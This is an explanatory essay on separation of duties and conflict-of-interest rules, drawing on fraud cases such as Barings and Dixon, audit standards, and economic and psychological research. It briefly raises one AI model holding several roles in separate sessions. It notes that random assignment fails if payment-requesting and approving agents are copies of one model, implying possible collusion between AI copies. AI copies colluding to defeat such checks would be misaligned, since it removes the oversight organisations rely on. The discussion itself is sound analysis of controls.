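# Separation of duties and conflict-of-interest rules in the professions, and what happens to them when one AI system fills many roles

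## Which roles must be kept apart, and what the rules are for

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that one person acting alone can't complete it, or at least can't complete it and hide a fault in it. Companies apply it to money, hospitals to drugs and organs, and courts to trials. The closely related conflict-of-interest rules limit what people may do when they must judge or act for someone else but have a competing interest or duty. Most professions have some version of both, though they differ a good deal on which roles to separate and how strictly.

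The simplest case is an ordinary purchase, such as a hospital department buying ten laptops. Someone has to order them, sign for the delivery, enter the invoice in the accounts and send the payment. An employee who does all four can order twelve laptops, take two home and record twelve as received. She can also register a company of her own, order laptops from it, sign for a delivery that never came, enter the invoice and pay it. The order, delivery note, invoice and payment record will all agree because she wrote them all. If a colleague who does not answer to her handles deliveries, the second scheme fails because there are no laptops to sign for, unless the colleague colludes with her.

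Fraud examiners call this a billing scheme. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 2,402 investigated frauds by employees, managers and owners, and found billing schemes in 508 of them (21%). The median loss was $90,000, and the median scheme ran for 14 months before detection. Investigators volunteered these cases, and undetected frauds are missing, so the data can't be used to work out how often companies suffer such a fraud.

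A thief can manage with fewer than four steps. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Former Yale Med School employee who stole 40 million dollars in electronics* (2022) describes an example. The finance director of the medical school's emergency department could both make and authorise purchases below $10,000; larger ones needed another approval. From 2013 or earlier, she ordered computer hardware, wrote on internal forms that it was for particular medical studies, and shipped it to an out-of-state business, which resold it and paid a company of hers. Yale lost about $40.5 million. If every order stayed under the limit, there must have been more than four thousand of them. Some were placed by her own staff at her direction, so involving other people gave no protection, because they worked for her.

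Organisations usually divide a transaction by function. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, known as *The Green Book*, tells managers to consider separating authority over an operation, custody of what it handles, and the accounting for it. For computer systems, *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the principle in terms of permissions. No user should have enough of them to misuse the system alone, so the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. NIST describes two ways to enforce this, static rules that define conflicting roles the same user can never hold, and dynamic rules that are checked at the moment of access. Under a dynamic rule, a clerk may prepare one payment and approve another that a colleague prepared, but cannot do both for the same payment.

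Incompatible roles are two roles that a rule forbids the same person or firm to hold in the same matter. For example, a lawyer can represent a plaintiff in one lawsuit and a defendant in another, but she can't represent both sides of the same lawsuit. Some rules are broader and forbid one person to hold both posts at all. Under California's Government Code section 1099, nobody may hold two public offices at once if either office can audit, overrule or supervise the other, or if there is a possibility of a significant clash of duties or loyalties between them, unless another law allows it. Nobody has to show that the officeholder has done anything wrong.

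### Why a conflict exists before any harm is done

The same holds for conflicts of interest generally. A person has a conflict of interest when their duty to judge or act for someone competes with another of their interests or duties, whether or not harm follows. Professionals often object to this last condition, saying they would never let money sway them, and some of them are surely right.

The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest* (2009), a committee report on commercial ties in American medicine, gives the fullest answer to this objection. The committee defined a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, and gave several reasons for disregarding the doctor's actual motives. Outsiders can't reliably determine them, because a doctor's work consists of many small judgments, and someone who reviewed them all would probably still not know what had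 influenced them. A serious attempt would also be slow and would intrude on many people's privacy. Even the doctor may not know. The committee cited research suggesting that small gifts can influence decisions, and that people can be influenced without being conscious of it.

It is often hard to judge a professional's decision instead of the motive behind it. Most patients cannot tell whether a prescription was right, and experts may only be able to tell after the damage is done. Many clinical decisions are also close calls, where a biased choice looks the same as an honest one.

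So the rules are based on what outsiders can see, mainly which roles a person holds and who pays them. They restrict many people who would have behaved well, but applying them to someone is not an accusation. According to CEBE's *conflict of interest*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of business ethics, being in a conflict is not unethical, but failing to do the right thing once in it can be. When a payment has in fact distorted a doctor's judgment, that is a different offence, such as malpractice or taking a kickback, and requires different procedures.

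Sources differ somewhat on what counts as a conflict of interest. The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Definition*, written for government employees in the Australian state of Victoria, includes "perceived" conflicts alongside actual and potential ones. The Institute of Medicine committee disliked contrasting perceived conflicts with actual ones. In its view, the contrast implies that a conflict becomes actual only once someone gives in to it. The contrast also lets the suspicions of badly informed people count as grounds for an accusation.

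The two bodies also classify clashes between duties differently. The committee used "conflict of interest" only for cases where one interest should clearly give way, as a doctor's income should to a patient's welfare. It called clashes between two legitimate duties "conflicts of obligation". The Victorian Public Sector Commission counts a conflict of duty as a type of conflict of interest. This wider usage suits the professions better. A lawyer who acted for both spouses in a divorce might earn the same fee whatever the outcome, but she would still owe them equal and conflicting duties.

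### Six pairs and four protections

The pairs below come up again and again in professional rules.

| Roles kept apart | Feared harm |
|---|---|
| Auditor and consultant to the same company | The auditor approves bad accounts to keep the consulting fees, or checks systems that its own firm designed |
| Prescriber and dispenser of drugs | The doctor prescribes more drugs, or dearer ones, because each sale earns money |
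| Judge and prosecutor | The person who brought the charge decides whether it holds |
| Lawyers for opposing sides | The lawyer holds back for one client, or uses that client's secrets for the other |
| Share analyst and investment banker | The analyst praises a company's shares to investors so that the bank wins the company's business |
| Doctor who declares death and transplant surgeon | The doctor gives up on a patient too early because someone else needs the organs |

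The rules vary in how strictly they separate roles. Doctors in some countries may lawfully sell what they prescribe. A bank can generally employ both analysts and investment bankers, provided it keeps the bankers from directing or rewarding the analysts' research. Auditing and consulting for the same client became a notorious combination when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001.

The harms in the right-hand column are of different kinds, and behind them stand four distinct protections.

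The first is that fraud needs an accomplice. With the purchase divided, a dishonest buyer has to recruit whoever signs for deliveries, and risks exposure by asking. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a standard for the state's computer systems, lists as a benefit that a user who attempts fraud would have to collude with at least one other user. Collusion is secret cooperation between people whose roles were separated so that each would limit the other. GAO concedes that separation cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, because two or more employees may collude.

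When people do act together, the losses are larger. In the ACFE cases, the median loss was $55,000 for frauds by one person, $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more, although the median duration was 12 months in each group. These figures are not evidence that separation fails, because the data exclude frauds that never started for want of an accomplice. Accomplices may make bigger thefts possible, or bigger thefts may need more people. ACFE also uses "collusion" for any agreement to defraud an organisation, including one with an outside bidder, so not all of these groups had bypassed an internal separation.

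The second protection is that the judge has no stake in the verdict. A judge here is anyone whose verdict other people rely on, such as an auditor who signs off accounts, an analyst who rates a share, or a doctor who decides that a patient needs a drug. The people who rely on a verdict usually can't check it themselves, so they depend on the judge having no reason to prefer one result.

Third, one client's secrets must be kept from its rival. A lawyer who has learned the lowest sum one side would accept can't forget it when she advises the other side. Even if she never reveals the figure, she knows which offers are worth making.

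The fourth protection is that a second person may catch an error. The Missouri Office of Administration lists both fewer errors and less fraud as benefits of separating duties. For example, a pharmacist who reads a prescription for ten times the normal dose can call the doctor before the patient takes it. This works only to the extent that the second person notices what the first one missed.

Imagining a workplace where everyone is honest helps tell the four apart. Making theft require an accomplice would protect nothing there, since nobody would be trying to steal. A second check would be as useful as ever, because honest people make mistakes. The other two would also keep most of their value, because a stake in the outcome can bias a sincere judgment and even a scrupulous lawyer can't unlearn what she knows.

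### One rule, several protections

A single rule often serves several of these purposes. One example is the rule that the doctor who prescribes a drug should not also dispense it. A doctor who earns nothing from the sale has no financial stake in deciding whether the patient needs the drug. The pharmacist who fills the prescription may also catch a wrong dose. And a doctor who wanted to write false prescriptions and sell the pills would have to deceive or recruit a pharmacist.

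The separation between declaring death and transplanting organs is similar, though the conflict of interest need not involve money. Under the World Health Organization's guiding principles on transplantation, which its assembly endorsed in 2010, doctors who determine a potential donor's death should not be directly involved in removing or transplanting the organs, or be responsible for the care of an intended recipient. The concern is that a doctor's duty to the donor could conflict with a duty to another patient, whose life may depend on those organs. The separation also gives some protection against error, since a surgeon new to the patient may notice a sign of life that the first doctor missed. It also prevents a doctor willing to declare a death early for the sake of the organs from carrying out the transplant alone.

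Hospitals differ on how much earlier in the process the separation should begin. Shaw, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Handling Conflicts of Interest in Deceased Organ Donation*, compared practice in four European countries. In Sweden, the intensive-care doctor who decides that further treatment is futile normally also raises donation with the family. Swedish doctors said it would be a "betrayal" to break their bond of trust with the family by handing the conversation to a stranger. In Britain, the consultant breaks the bad news and a specialist nurse then takes over. According to national guidelines there, the nurse's involvement significantly raises the rate of consent. The Swedish objection still deserves some weight, because separation can mean that the family loses the one doctor they know.

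Formally separating roles may also achieve less than it seems to. *Ethical Issues in Uncontrolled Donation After Circulatory Determination of Death* (2025) reviewed the literature on organ donation after a sudden cardiac arrest that doctors fail to reverse. It found many proposals to separate the treating team from the transplant team, but also an acknowledgement that the conflict would remain if the two teams were in contact.

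### The kinds of remedy

Once a rule-maker has spotted a conflict, there are five common things to do about it.

- A ban forbids the combination outright, as Dutch law does when it bars the doctor who determines death from removing or implanting the organ.
- Disclosure leaves the combination in place and tells the people affected, who can then discount the advice or go elsewhere.
- Consent requires those people to agree to the arrangement once they know about it.
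- Recusal takes a person out of one decision while they keep their post; a Spanish donor coordinator who works as an intensive-care doctor, for example, stays out of decisions to withdraw treatment in that unit.
- An information barrier is a rule or arrangement that stops what one part of a firm knows about a client from reaching colleagues who serve a rival.

CEBE gives the standard advice in order of preference: avoid the conflict if you can, otherwise disclose it and, if possible, leave the decision to someone else. These remedies aren't interchangeable, because they affect different protections. An information barrier protects each client's secrets, but the firm still earns fees from both clients. A patient who is told that the doctor profits from a drug still can't tell whether the drug is necessary. Neither an information barrier nor disclosure adds a second reviewer to check the work.

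Sometimes none of the five fits. An office with two employees may be unable to divide a purchase into four, and GAO asks managers in that position to design alternative controls. The owner of a small firm, for example, might check the bank statements herself. The Institute of Medicine committee likewise accepted that some conflicts may continue if the relationship's expected benefits outweigh the risks that remain after safeguards.

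All of these rules assume that the roles belong to people or firms. GAO, for instance, wants information technology responsibilities divided so that "one individual" does not control every critical stage of a process. But many copies of a model (a trained AI system) can run at once, each in a session with its own instructions, documents and permissions. One model could therefore order the laptops, record the invoice and approve the payment in three separate sessions. Which of the four protections would still hold in that case?

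## Splitting a transaction so that fraud needs an accomplice

Accountants add reconciliation to GAO's three functions of authority, custody and accounting, and try to give each of the four to a different person. Reconciliation means comparing the records with independent evidence, such as a bank statement or a stock count. Many pairs of these functions are dangerous to give to one person. A cashier who also keeps the customers' accounts can pocket a payment and write off the debt as uncollectable. A bookkeeper who also does the reconciliation can enter a false figure and then report that it matches the bank's.

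### Why the books can balance when nothing has arrived

The best-known analysis of why this works is *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, a security specialist at an accounting firm. They argued that military computer security was mainly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about stopping people from falsifying records. Businesses had two methods for doing this that were older than computers.

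One mechanism is what Clark and Wilson called the well-formed transaction. Staff can change data only through approved procedures, which keep the data consistent and commonly leave a log. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk who records a cheque as money leaving the cash account must also enter the same sum against what the company owes its suppliers. If either entry is wrong, the totals don't balance.

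These procedures keep the books consistent with each other, but they can't ensure that the books are true. Suppose a buyer invents an order for ten laptops at $1,000 each. She records $10,000 of new equipment and a $10,000 debt to the supplier. Then she pays the debt, which reduces both the debt and the company's cash by $10,000. Every entry has a matching entry and the totals are right. The books show that the company exchanged cash for equipment, but the equipment doesn't exist. No check within the books will reveal this, and the computer can't check whether the laptops are in the storeroom.

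The other method, separation of duties, is meant to keep the books consistent with the world. In Clark and Wilson's purchase example, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the arrival of the invoice, and authorise the payment. The payment should go ahead only once the other steps are complete. Unless some of these people conspire, the records should match what is in the storeroom.

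Clark and Wilson applied the same idea to the approved procedures. No one who can write or certify a procedure should be able to run it on live data. Otherwise a programmer could write and run a procedure that paid him, and the system would treat it as legitimate.

### Static and dynamic separation

A company still has to decide how permanently to divide its staff. Sandhu's *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (1990) works through this choice using the example of a cheque. A clerk prepares a voucher, which requests payment and names the account to charge, and a supervisor approves it. A different clerk then issues the cheque, so a fraud would need two clerks and a supervisor.

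A static rule would permanently divide the clerks into preparers and issuers, while a dynamic rule would only stop clerks from issuing cheques for vouchers they had prepared themselves. The static rule is easier to check, because an inspector only needs a list of who holds which role. But it is also rigid, because no cheques can go out if the only issuer is ill.

To apply a dynamic rule, someone has to know who has already handled each voucher. On a paper form, the next clerk can see Tom's signature and refuse to let him sign again, provided the clerk looks. In a computer system of that period, the record of who did what was usually in a separate log. Sandhu proposed storing the names with the voucher itself, so that the system would reject Tom's attempt to issue a cheque he had prepared. Clark and Wilson had thought dynamic separation very difficult to build and wanted it to be optional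 at most. Sandhu disagreed, partly because offices need it. Supervisors fill in for clerks at lunchtime, and without a dynamic rule, a supervisor who prepared a voucher could then approve it.

Accounts are harder to protect than vouchers. A voucher is finished after a few steps, but an account may receive hundreds of entries, and a firm with a few dozen clerks can't require a different clerk for each entry. Sandhu proposed letting staff change an account only by processing a voucher, and recording who opened the account. The supervisor who opened an account could then never approve cheques charged to it.

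Some of Sandhu's contemporaries argued that once a program made the decisions, the steps no longer needed separating. A single program could prepare, approve and issue, they said, as long as the programmer wasn't the person using it. Sandhu wanted three programs, with no programmer able to modify all of them. Under his design, fraud would still need an accomplice, but the accomplice would have to be another programmer.

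### Collusion, and what random assignment does about it

All of this fails if the people in the separate roles collude. Clark and Wilson noted that auditors routinely certify a system on the assumption that nobody has done so. They admitted that this might seem risky but said that separation had proved very effective in practice, though they offered no figures. They also suggested choosing at random who performs each step, so that a conspiracy could succeed only by luck.

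Suppose ten employees can sign for deliveries and one of them would sign for laptops that never came. If a dishonest buyer can choose who signs, or always works with that colleague, every false order succeeds. If the company picks the signer at random, each false order has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding, and the chance that five all succeed is 1 in 100,000. With three willing colleagues out of ten, the chance is 3 in 10 for one order and about 1 in 400 for five. Requiring two randomly chosen signers for each delivery would then lower the chance for one order from 3 in 10 to 1 in 15.

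So random assignment is strongest against repeated theft. Someone planning a single very large theft might accept odds of 3 in 10. If the buyer can see the rota before she orders, she can wait until an accomplice is on duty. The calculation also assumes that most colleagues are unwilling. If all ten would sign, random assignment gives no protection, so it matters whether the AI agents that request and approve payments are copies of one model.

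Economists have studied a related problem, in which a company bribes the officials who regulate it. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled a government whose regulators may not act in the public interest. They found that splitting the regulatory tasks, and the means of monitoring the company, among several regulators could make bribery easier to prevent.

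Splitting an investigation between regulators can make bribery easier to deter, roughly because each regulator knows less. Suppose, for illustration, that two regulators each investigate part of a firm's business, and one finds something the firm wants to hide. Her silence might be worth $1 million to the firm if her colleague has found nothing, but only $400,000 if he has already reported a problem. If she doesn't know which is the case and wants a deal the firm is sure to accept, she can't ask for more than $400,000. The government can then keep her honest with a reward slightly above that. A single regulator who knew everything could demand the full $1 million whenever silence was worth that much.

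Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators making "safe" offers of this kind, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. A regulator who was prepared to gamble might ask for $1 million anyway. The regulators also have to be rivals, because if they shared what they knew, they could bargain as one. In a related model, Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that having two regulators reduced the extra profit a firm earns by knowing more than they do, but made the use of resources less efficient. Both results are theoretical, so they identify conditions under which separation could help but don't measure how often it has.

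### Nick Leeson at Barings

At a bank, traders make deals, and a separate back office processes them and keeps the records that would expose a trader's false report. Nick Leeson ran both trading and the back office at Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary of a British merchant bank.

The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) gives the official account of what happened. Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, summarised its findings for Parliament on the day of publication, in a statement recorded in Hansard (1995). Leeson became general manager and head trader in Singapore in 1992, and the unauthorised trading began almost immediately.

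He was authorised to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges while holding positions that offset each other, which should have carried almost no risk. Instead he bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains that controlling both offices allowed him to trade without permission and then alter the number and details of the trades. He hid the losses in secret accounts.

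The losses exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. Barings' draft accounts for 1994 nevertheless showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million. By 27 February 1995 the losses had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The group had recorded capital of only about £350 million at the end of 1994.

In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors recommended that Leeson stop running the back office. According to IIA Australia, a body for internal auditors, they reportedly called his control of the front and back offices an excessive concentration of power. Management didn't make the change. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought the bank might have survived its losses at the end of 1994, so acting on the advice that autumn could have saved it.

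Besides the missing separation in Singapore, Barings had no independent check in London on Leeson's requests for cash. He needed the cash to cover his losses, and London staff sent most of it. Managers there seem to have believed they were lending the money to clients. That would have meant Barings had lent more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million as security. The London staff were separate from Leeson and could have refused him, but he didn't need to recruit them because they didn't check. British investigators couldn't determine whether he had acted alone, because legal obstacles kept some of the Singapore documents from them.

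The external auditors didn't stop him either. Coopers & Lybrand's Singapore firm, which audited the subsidiary for 1994, judged its controls satisfactory. Clarke told Parliament that this was hard to reconcile with one man holding both roles. Deloitte & Touche in Singapore had audited the subsidiary for the two previous years. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* summarises a court ruling that those audits were negligent. The court did not hold the firm liable for losses after April 1994, and it reduced the damages partly because the subsidiary had also been negligent. Leeson had also worked to mislead the auditors. Confidential documents described by The Independent after the collapse accused him of lying to them and shredding trading records.

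### Rita Crundwell in Dixon

Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, stole $53.7 million from the city over two decades, or around $3,400 for each of its about 16,000 residents. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois described how she did it in *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*.

In December 1990 Crundwell opened a bank account in the city's name that only she controlled. Its title suggested a reserve fund for sewers, though the city had no such fund. She moved money between the city's real accounts, then into the secret one, and spent it on a horse-breeding business, houses and vehicles. She took $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008. At budget meetings she blamed the city's shortage of money on the economy and on late payments from the state.

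Crundwell's transactions on 8 September 2009 show how this got past the audits. She wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 from two city accounts and paid them into a third. From that account she wrote a cheque for $350,000, payable to "Treasurer", and deposited it in the secret account. She then moved $225,000 to her horse business to cover a cheque for a horse. She also made a false invoice from the State of Illinois for $350,000, for a sewer project the state had supposedly completed. An auditor who looked up the $350,000 payment would have found an invoice for exactly that amount. She made 159 such invoices in all.

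This was the kind of fictitious purchase Clark and Wilson describe, with a missing sewer instead of missing goods. Dixon's outside auditors were formally separate from Crundwell, but when they compared a payment with its invoice, both documents came from her. They could have learned more by calling the state or asking to see the sewer.

One of the audit firms may have been less separate than it looked. According to Dixon's later finance director, in CPA Practice Advisor (2013), CliftonLarsonAllen also did the city's monthly bookkeeping and payroll, so it was probably auditing its own work to some extent. The city sued, and its lawyer argued that the firm had let millions leave the city's accounts without standard accounting tests, the Star Tribune reported. Shaw Local's *Dixon to recoup $40 million* (2013) reports a $40 million settlement. CliftonLarsonAllen, the city's auditor until 2005,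 paid $35.15 million of it, and the city's bank paid $3.85 million. Because the parties settled out of court, there was no verdict on whether the firm had been negligent. The bank admitted no liability, according to Accounting Today's *CliftonLarsonAllen to Pay $35M to Settle City Lawsuit*.

Crundwell was caught when someone other than the comptroller reconciled the city's accounts while she was on leave. She normally collected the city's mail herself, and when she was away she had a relative or another employee set aside anything of hers, including statements for the secret account. In 2011 she took twelve weeks of unpaid leave on top of her paid holiday. The employee who took over her duties asked for all of the city's bank statements, noticed an unfamiliar account and showed the records to the mayor, who had never heard of the account.

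### What the fraud figures can and can't show

Barings and Dixon are famous because the losses were so large. The ACFE cases from 2024 and 2025 are more ordinary, with a median loss of $104,000. Two or more people took part in 49% of them, and those cases had a median loss of $224,000, about four times the median for frauds by one person. The losses in the two groups overlap a good deal, though. A quarter of the frauds by one person cost at least $250,000, twice the median for frauds by two people.

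Many of the accomplices worked outside the organization. Vendors made up 29% and customers 11%, compared with 48% for other employees, and ACFE found higher median losses when the accomplice was an outsider. Dividing a purchase among employees does little against some of these schemes. If a vendor charges $1,500 for a $1,000 laptop and shares the difference with the buyer, the laptop still arrives, a colleague truthfully signs for it, and the invoice matches the order. To catch the fraud, someone would have to question the price.

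ACFE also asked the examiners for the main weakness that contributed to each fraud. They blamed a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, someone overriding existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. ACFE then compared losses at organisations with and without each of 18 anti-fraud controls. Some of its figures are below, along with how common each control was in smaller and larger organisations.

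| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | In use, under 100 employees | In use, 100 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 41% | 79% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 16% | 52% |
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8% | 32% |
| External audit of accounts | $100,000 | $150,000 | 51% | 91% |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 57% | 95% |

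This table doesn't show how much each control saves. Organisations with a code of conduct had half the median loss of those without one, but it's hard to believe that the code itself made the difference. Organisations that write such codes probably also do many other things that limit theft. The same doubt applies to the rest of the table, although surprise audits and mandatory holidays at least have an obvious way of working, as the Dixon case showed.

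Separation of duties isn't among the 18 controls, so the survey has no direct estimate of its effect. ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest case they had investigated in the period, so small thefts are under-represented and the typical loss is probably lower than $104,000. Its widely repeated figure that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud is the examiners' estimate, not a measurement.

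### What small organisations do instead

A small organisation may not have enough people to separate duties fully. In ACFE's data, organisations with fewer than 100 employees had a median loss of $126,000, which was slightly more than the median for the largest organisations and a far bigger share of their income. The frauds that separation should hinder were also more common among their cases. False billing occurred in 28% of them, against 18% in larger organisations, and tampering with cheques and payments in 18%, against 8%.

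Even so, hiring someone just to divide the work may not be worth it. A clerk on $45,000 a year would cost $135,000 over three years, more than the median loss, and a firm that never suffered a fraud would have spent the money anyway. Dixon is a counterexample. Crundwell took an average of more than $2.5 million a year, over thirty times her final salary of $80,000, so paying almost any second person to look at the bank statements would have saved Dixon far more than it cost.

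Most small organisations look for something cheaper. One option is dynamic separation, in which two people share all the work but neither handles both ends of the same payment. Anderson reported for the Illinois Radio Network that Dixon's lawyer, Devon Bruce, suggested other checks after the case. Bruce said the bank could have required a second signatory for the account, and the audit firm could have rotated its staff, telephoned vendors about their invoices, and asked to see the police cars and sewers the city had supposedly bought.

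Mandatory holidays cost little if someone else does the absent employee's job. Crundwell had been away before, but her colleagues had only sorted her mail. Measures like these mostly catch a theft after it has happened, whereas a second signatory can stop a payment before the money leaves. Late checks save more when they happen more often. If the mayor had received every city account's statement directly from the bank each month, he could have found the secret account in early 1991, when it held thousands of dollars of the city's money rather than millions.

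## Why one person given two opposed tasks does one of them badly

Dividing the steps of a payment among several employees protects against theft. Many professions also separate roles in which nobody expects theft, because an honest person can still do one job badly when it conflicts with another. Economists attribute this to how organisations pay and judge people. Psychologists add that a role can change what a person sincerely believes, even when no money depends on it.

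### Effort goes where the pay is

Suppose an officer in a benefits office has to find both overpaid and underpaid claimants. Her managers can count the money she recovers from overpaid claimants, but not the underpaid claimants she overlooks, most of whom don't know that the office owes them anything.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled jobs of this kind. One of their own examples was a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would drive out the teaching of creative thinking. In a simple version of the model, the officer spends t₁ hours a day on overpayments and t₂ hours on underpayments, and earns

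pay = b + a × (t₁ + luck).

Here b is a fixed wage and a is a bonus for each hour's worth of recovered money. Luck affects how much she recovers, because some days' files contain more errors than others. The two tasks are equally tiring, but an extra hour on overpayments earns her the bonus a on average, while an extra hour on underpayments earns her nothing. Any bonus, however small, therefore leads her to abandon the underpaid claimants. Without one, she doesn't mind how she divides her day and will do as her managers ask.

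Suppose t hours on either task are worth $200 × √t to the public. The first hours are worth the most because they catch the most obvious errors. An officer works 8 hours for a fixed wage and 9 with a bonus.

| Arrangement | Total hours on overpayments | Total hours on underpayments | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, fixed wage | 4 | 4 | $800 |
| One officer, bonus for recovered money | 9 | 0 | $600 |
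| Two officers sharing both tasks, fixed wages | 8 | 8 | $1,131 |
| Two officers with one task each, bonus for recovered money | 9 | 8 | $1,166 |

The bonus makes a single officer work an extra hour, but her day's work is worth $200 less. She would have to spend 16 hours on overpayments to make up for what she neglects. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when both tasks matter enough, the best contract for an employee in this position is a fixed wage, even if one task is easy to measure. They thought this might explain why employers use bonuses much less than economic theory predicted.

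With two officers, the office can bring back the bonus by giving each of them one task. In this example the change is worth about $35 a day, minus the extra pay the first officer needs for a longer day and a less predictable income. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer who can divide many small tasks freely should put the easiest to measure in one job and the hardest in another, even if the two workers are equally able.

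The employer can also forbid a competing activity. In the model, employers should restrict side activities most tightly when the main job is hard to measure and reward. An employer may even be right to ban the more valuable of two activities, because employees would spend too much time on it. Rules on incompatible roles often follow this reasoning. It is hard to measure whether an audit was honest and easy to count consulting fees, so one can object to auditors selling advice without thinking the advice is bad.

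The model is exaggerated, since most officers would feel some duty to underpaid claimants and wouldn't drop them for a few dollars. Holmstrom and Milgrom also acknowledged that some tasks can't be separated, such as working fast and working carefully on the same item.

### When evidence for both sides cancels out

A fixed wage gives an investigator little reason to search hard for evidence that may not exist. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) studied investigators whose reward depends on the decision that follows their work. They assume, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy*, that a decision is easier to verify than the information behind it. For example, a lawyer's fee may depend on winning the case and on the damages, but not on how good the argument was.

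Suppose a town has money for a library or a swimming pool. If it sees evidence for only one, it funds that one. If it sees evidence for both or neither, it splits the money. Searching for evidence on one side takes $300 worth of work and succeeds one time in four. The calculation below uses formulas from an early version of the model in Tirole's *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993).

The town first hires a single investigator and promises him a bonus if either project wins outright. Rewarding a split would be pointless, since the town also splits the money when he does nothing. If he searches only for evidence for the library, he has a 4 in 16 chance of the bonus. If he searches for evidence for both projects, each has a 3 in 16 chance of winning outright, so his chance of the bonus is 6 in 16. The second search adds only 2 in 16 because, although it wins him a bonus he would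 have missed three times in sixteen, one time in sixteen it cancels evidence he already had and loses him the bonus. The bonus must be at least $2,400 for the second search to be worth $300 of work to him, and the town then pays $900 on average for $600 worth of work.

Now suppose the town hires two advocates, each of whom gets a bonus only if their own project wins outright. Each has a 3 in 16 chance of winning, so a bonus of $1,600 makes the search just worthwhile. On average the town pays each advocate $300, or $600 in total. It gets the same two searches for a third less, because the pool's advocate doesn't mind undermining the library's case.

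If a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, the single investigator needs a bonus of K/[x(1 − 2x)] to search both sides, and each advocate needs K/[x(1 − x)] to search one. When x is one half or more, no bonus of this kind, however large, will make the investigator search both sides. For example, if searches succeed 60% of the time, he has a 60% chance of the bonus if he searches one side and only a 48% chance if he searches both.

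This all assumes that pay depends on the decision reached. If the town could instead pay $1,200 for each piece of evidence, one investigator would do both searches for an average of $600. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extended the model to contracts that reward information and still found partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

Using advocates has drawbacks too, mainly because they hide evidence. If the library's advocate finds a survey showing that the town needs a pool, she will hide it. If the pool's advocate has found nothing, the town will then split the money when it ought to build the pool. For this reason, Tirole expected systems of advocates to settle for the status quo too often. A single investigator who can hide evidence makes the opposite mistake. When he finds evidence for both projects, he shows the town only one piece to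 collect his bonus.

Two advocates may also duplicate each other's work. The single investigator earns $300 more than his searches cost him, which would cover some background reading on the town's finances. Two advocates would each have to do that reading and would expect to be paid for it. If the reading is $150 worth of work for each of them, they cost the town $900, the same as the investigator.

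The order of the searches also matters. Once the library's advocate has found something, the pool can get half the money at best, so the pool's advocate will stop looking if a split earns them nothing. Beniers and colleagues showed that keeping both advocates searching requires rewarding them for splits, which makes them more expensive to employ. It is cheaper to let one finish first and then set the other's reward according to what the first one found, although this takes longer or leaves less time for each search. Many European governments draw up budgets in this order, with ministries arguing for their spending before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

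*The economics of clear advice* proposes keeping a single adviser and ruling out compromises. An adviser who must choose one extreme or the other has more to lose from guessing, so they have more reason to find out the facts. This approach wouldn't suit a decision where the compromise is often right.

### Bias that its owner can't see

The people in these models know what they are neglecting, so paying for honesty or punishing dishonesty might correct it. But Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them.

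Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering investing in it. Those assigned to the company approved 29% of its accounts, and those assigned to the investor approved 21%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 4% of the time. The valuations made by the auditors assigned to the company also leaned in its favour, but by too little to rule out chance.

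This difference is modest, but it came from a very weak prompt, with no real client and no fee. The auditors also had reasons to be on guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an audit firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

Two further experiments tested whether people could drop a partisan view when paid to do so. Each divided 112 participants, mostly in their twenties, into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their own side on the price. Then they gave the experimenter a private valuation, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. They earned $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on.

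In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap didn't depend detectably on whether agents had a fixed fee, a share in the result or the hope of future business. The agents knew that their role might have influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the other experiment every agent had a fixed fee, and sellers' agents still averaged $16.5 million and buyers' agents $11.3 million. The agents were offered a bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', and 57% took it, but only 25% were that close.

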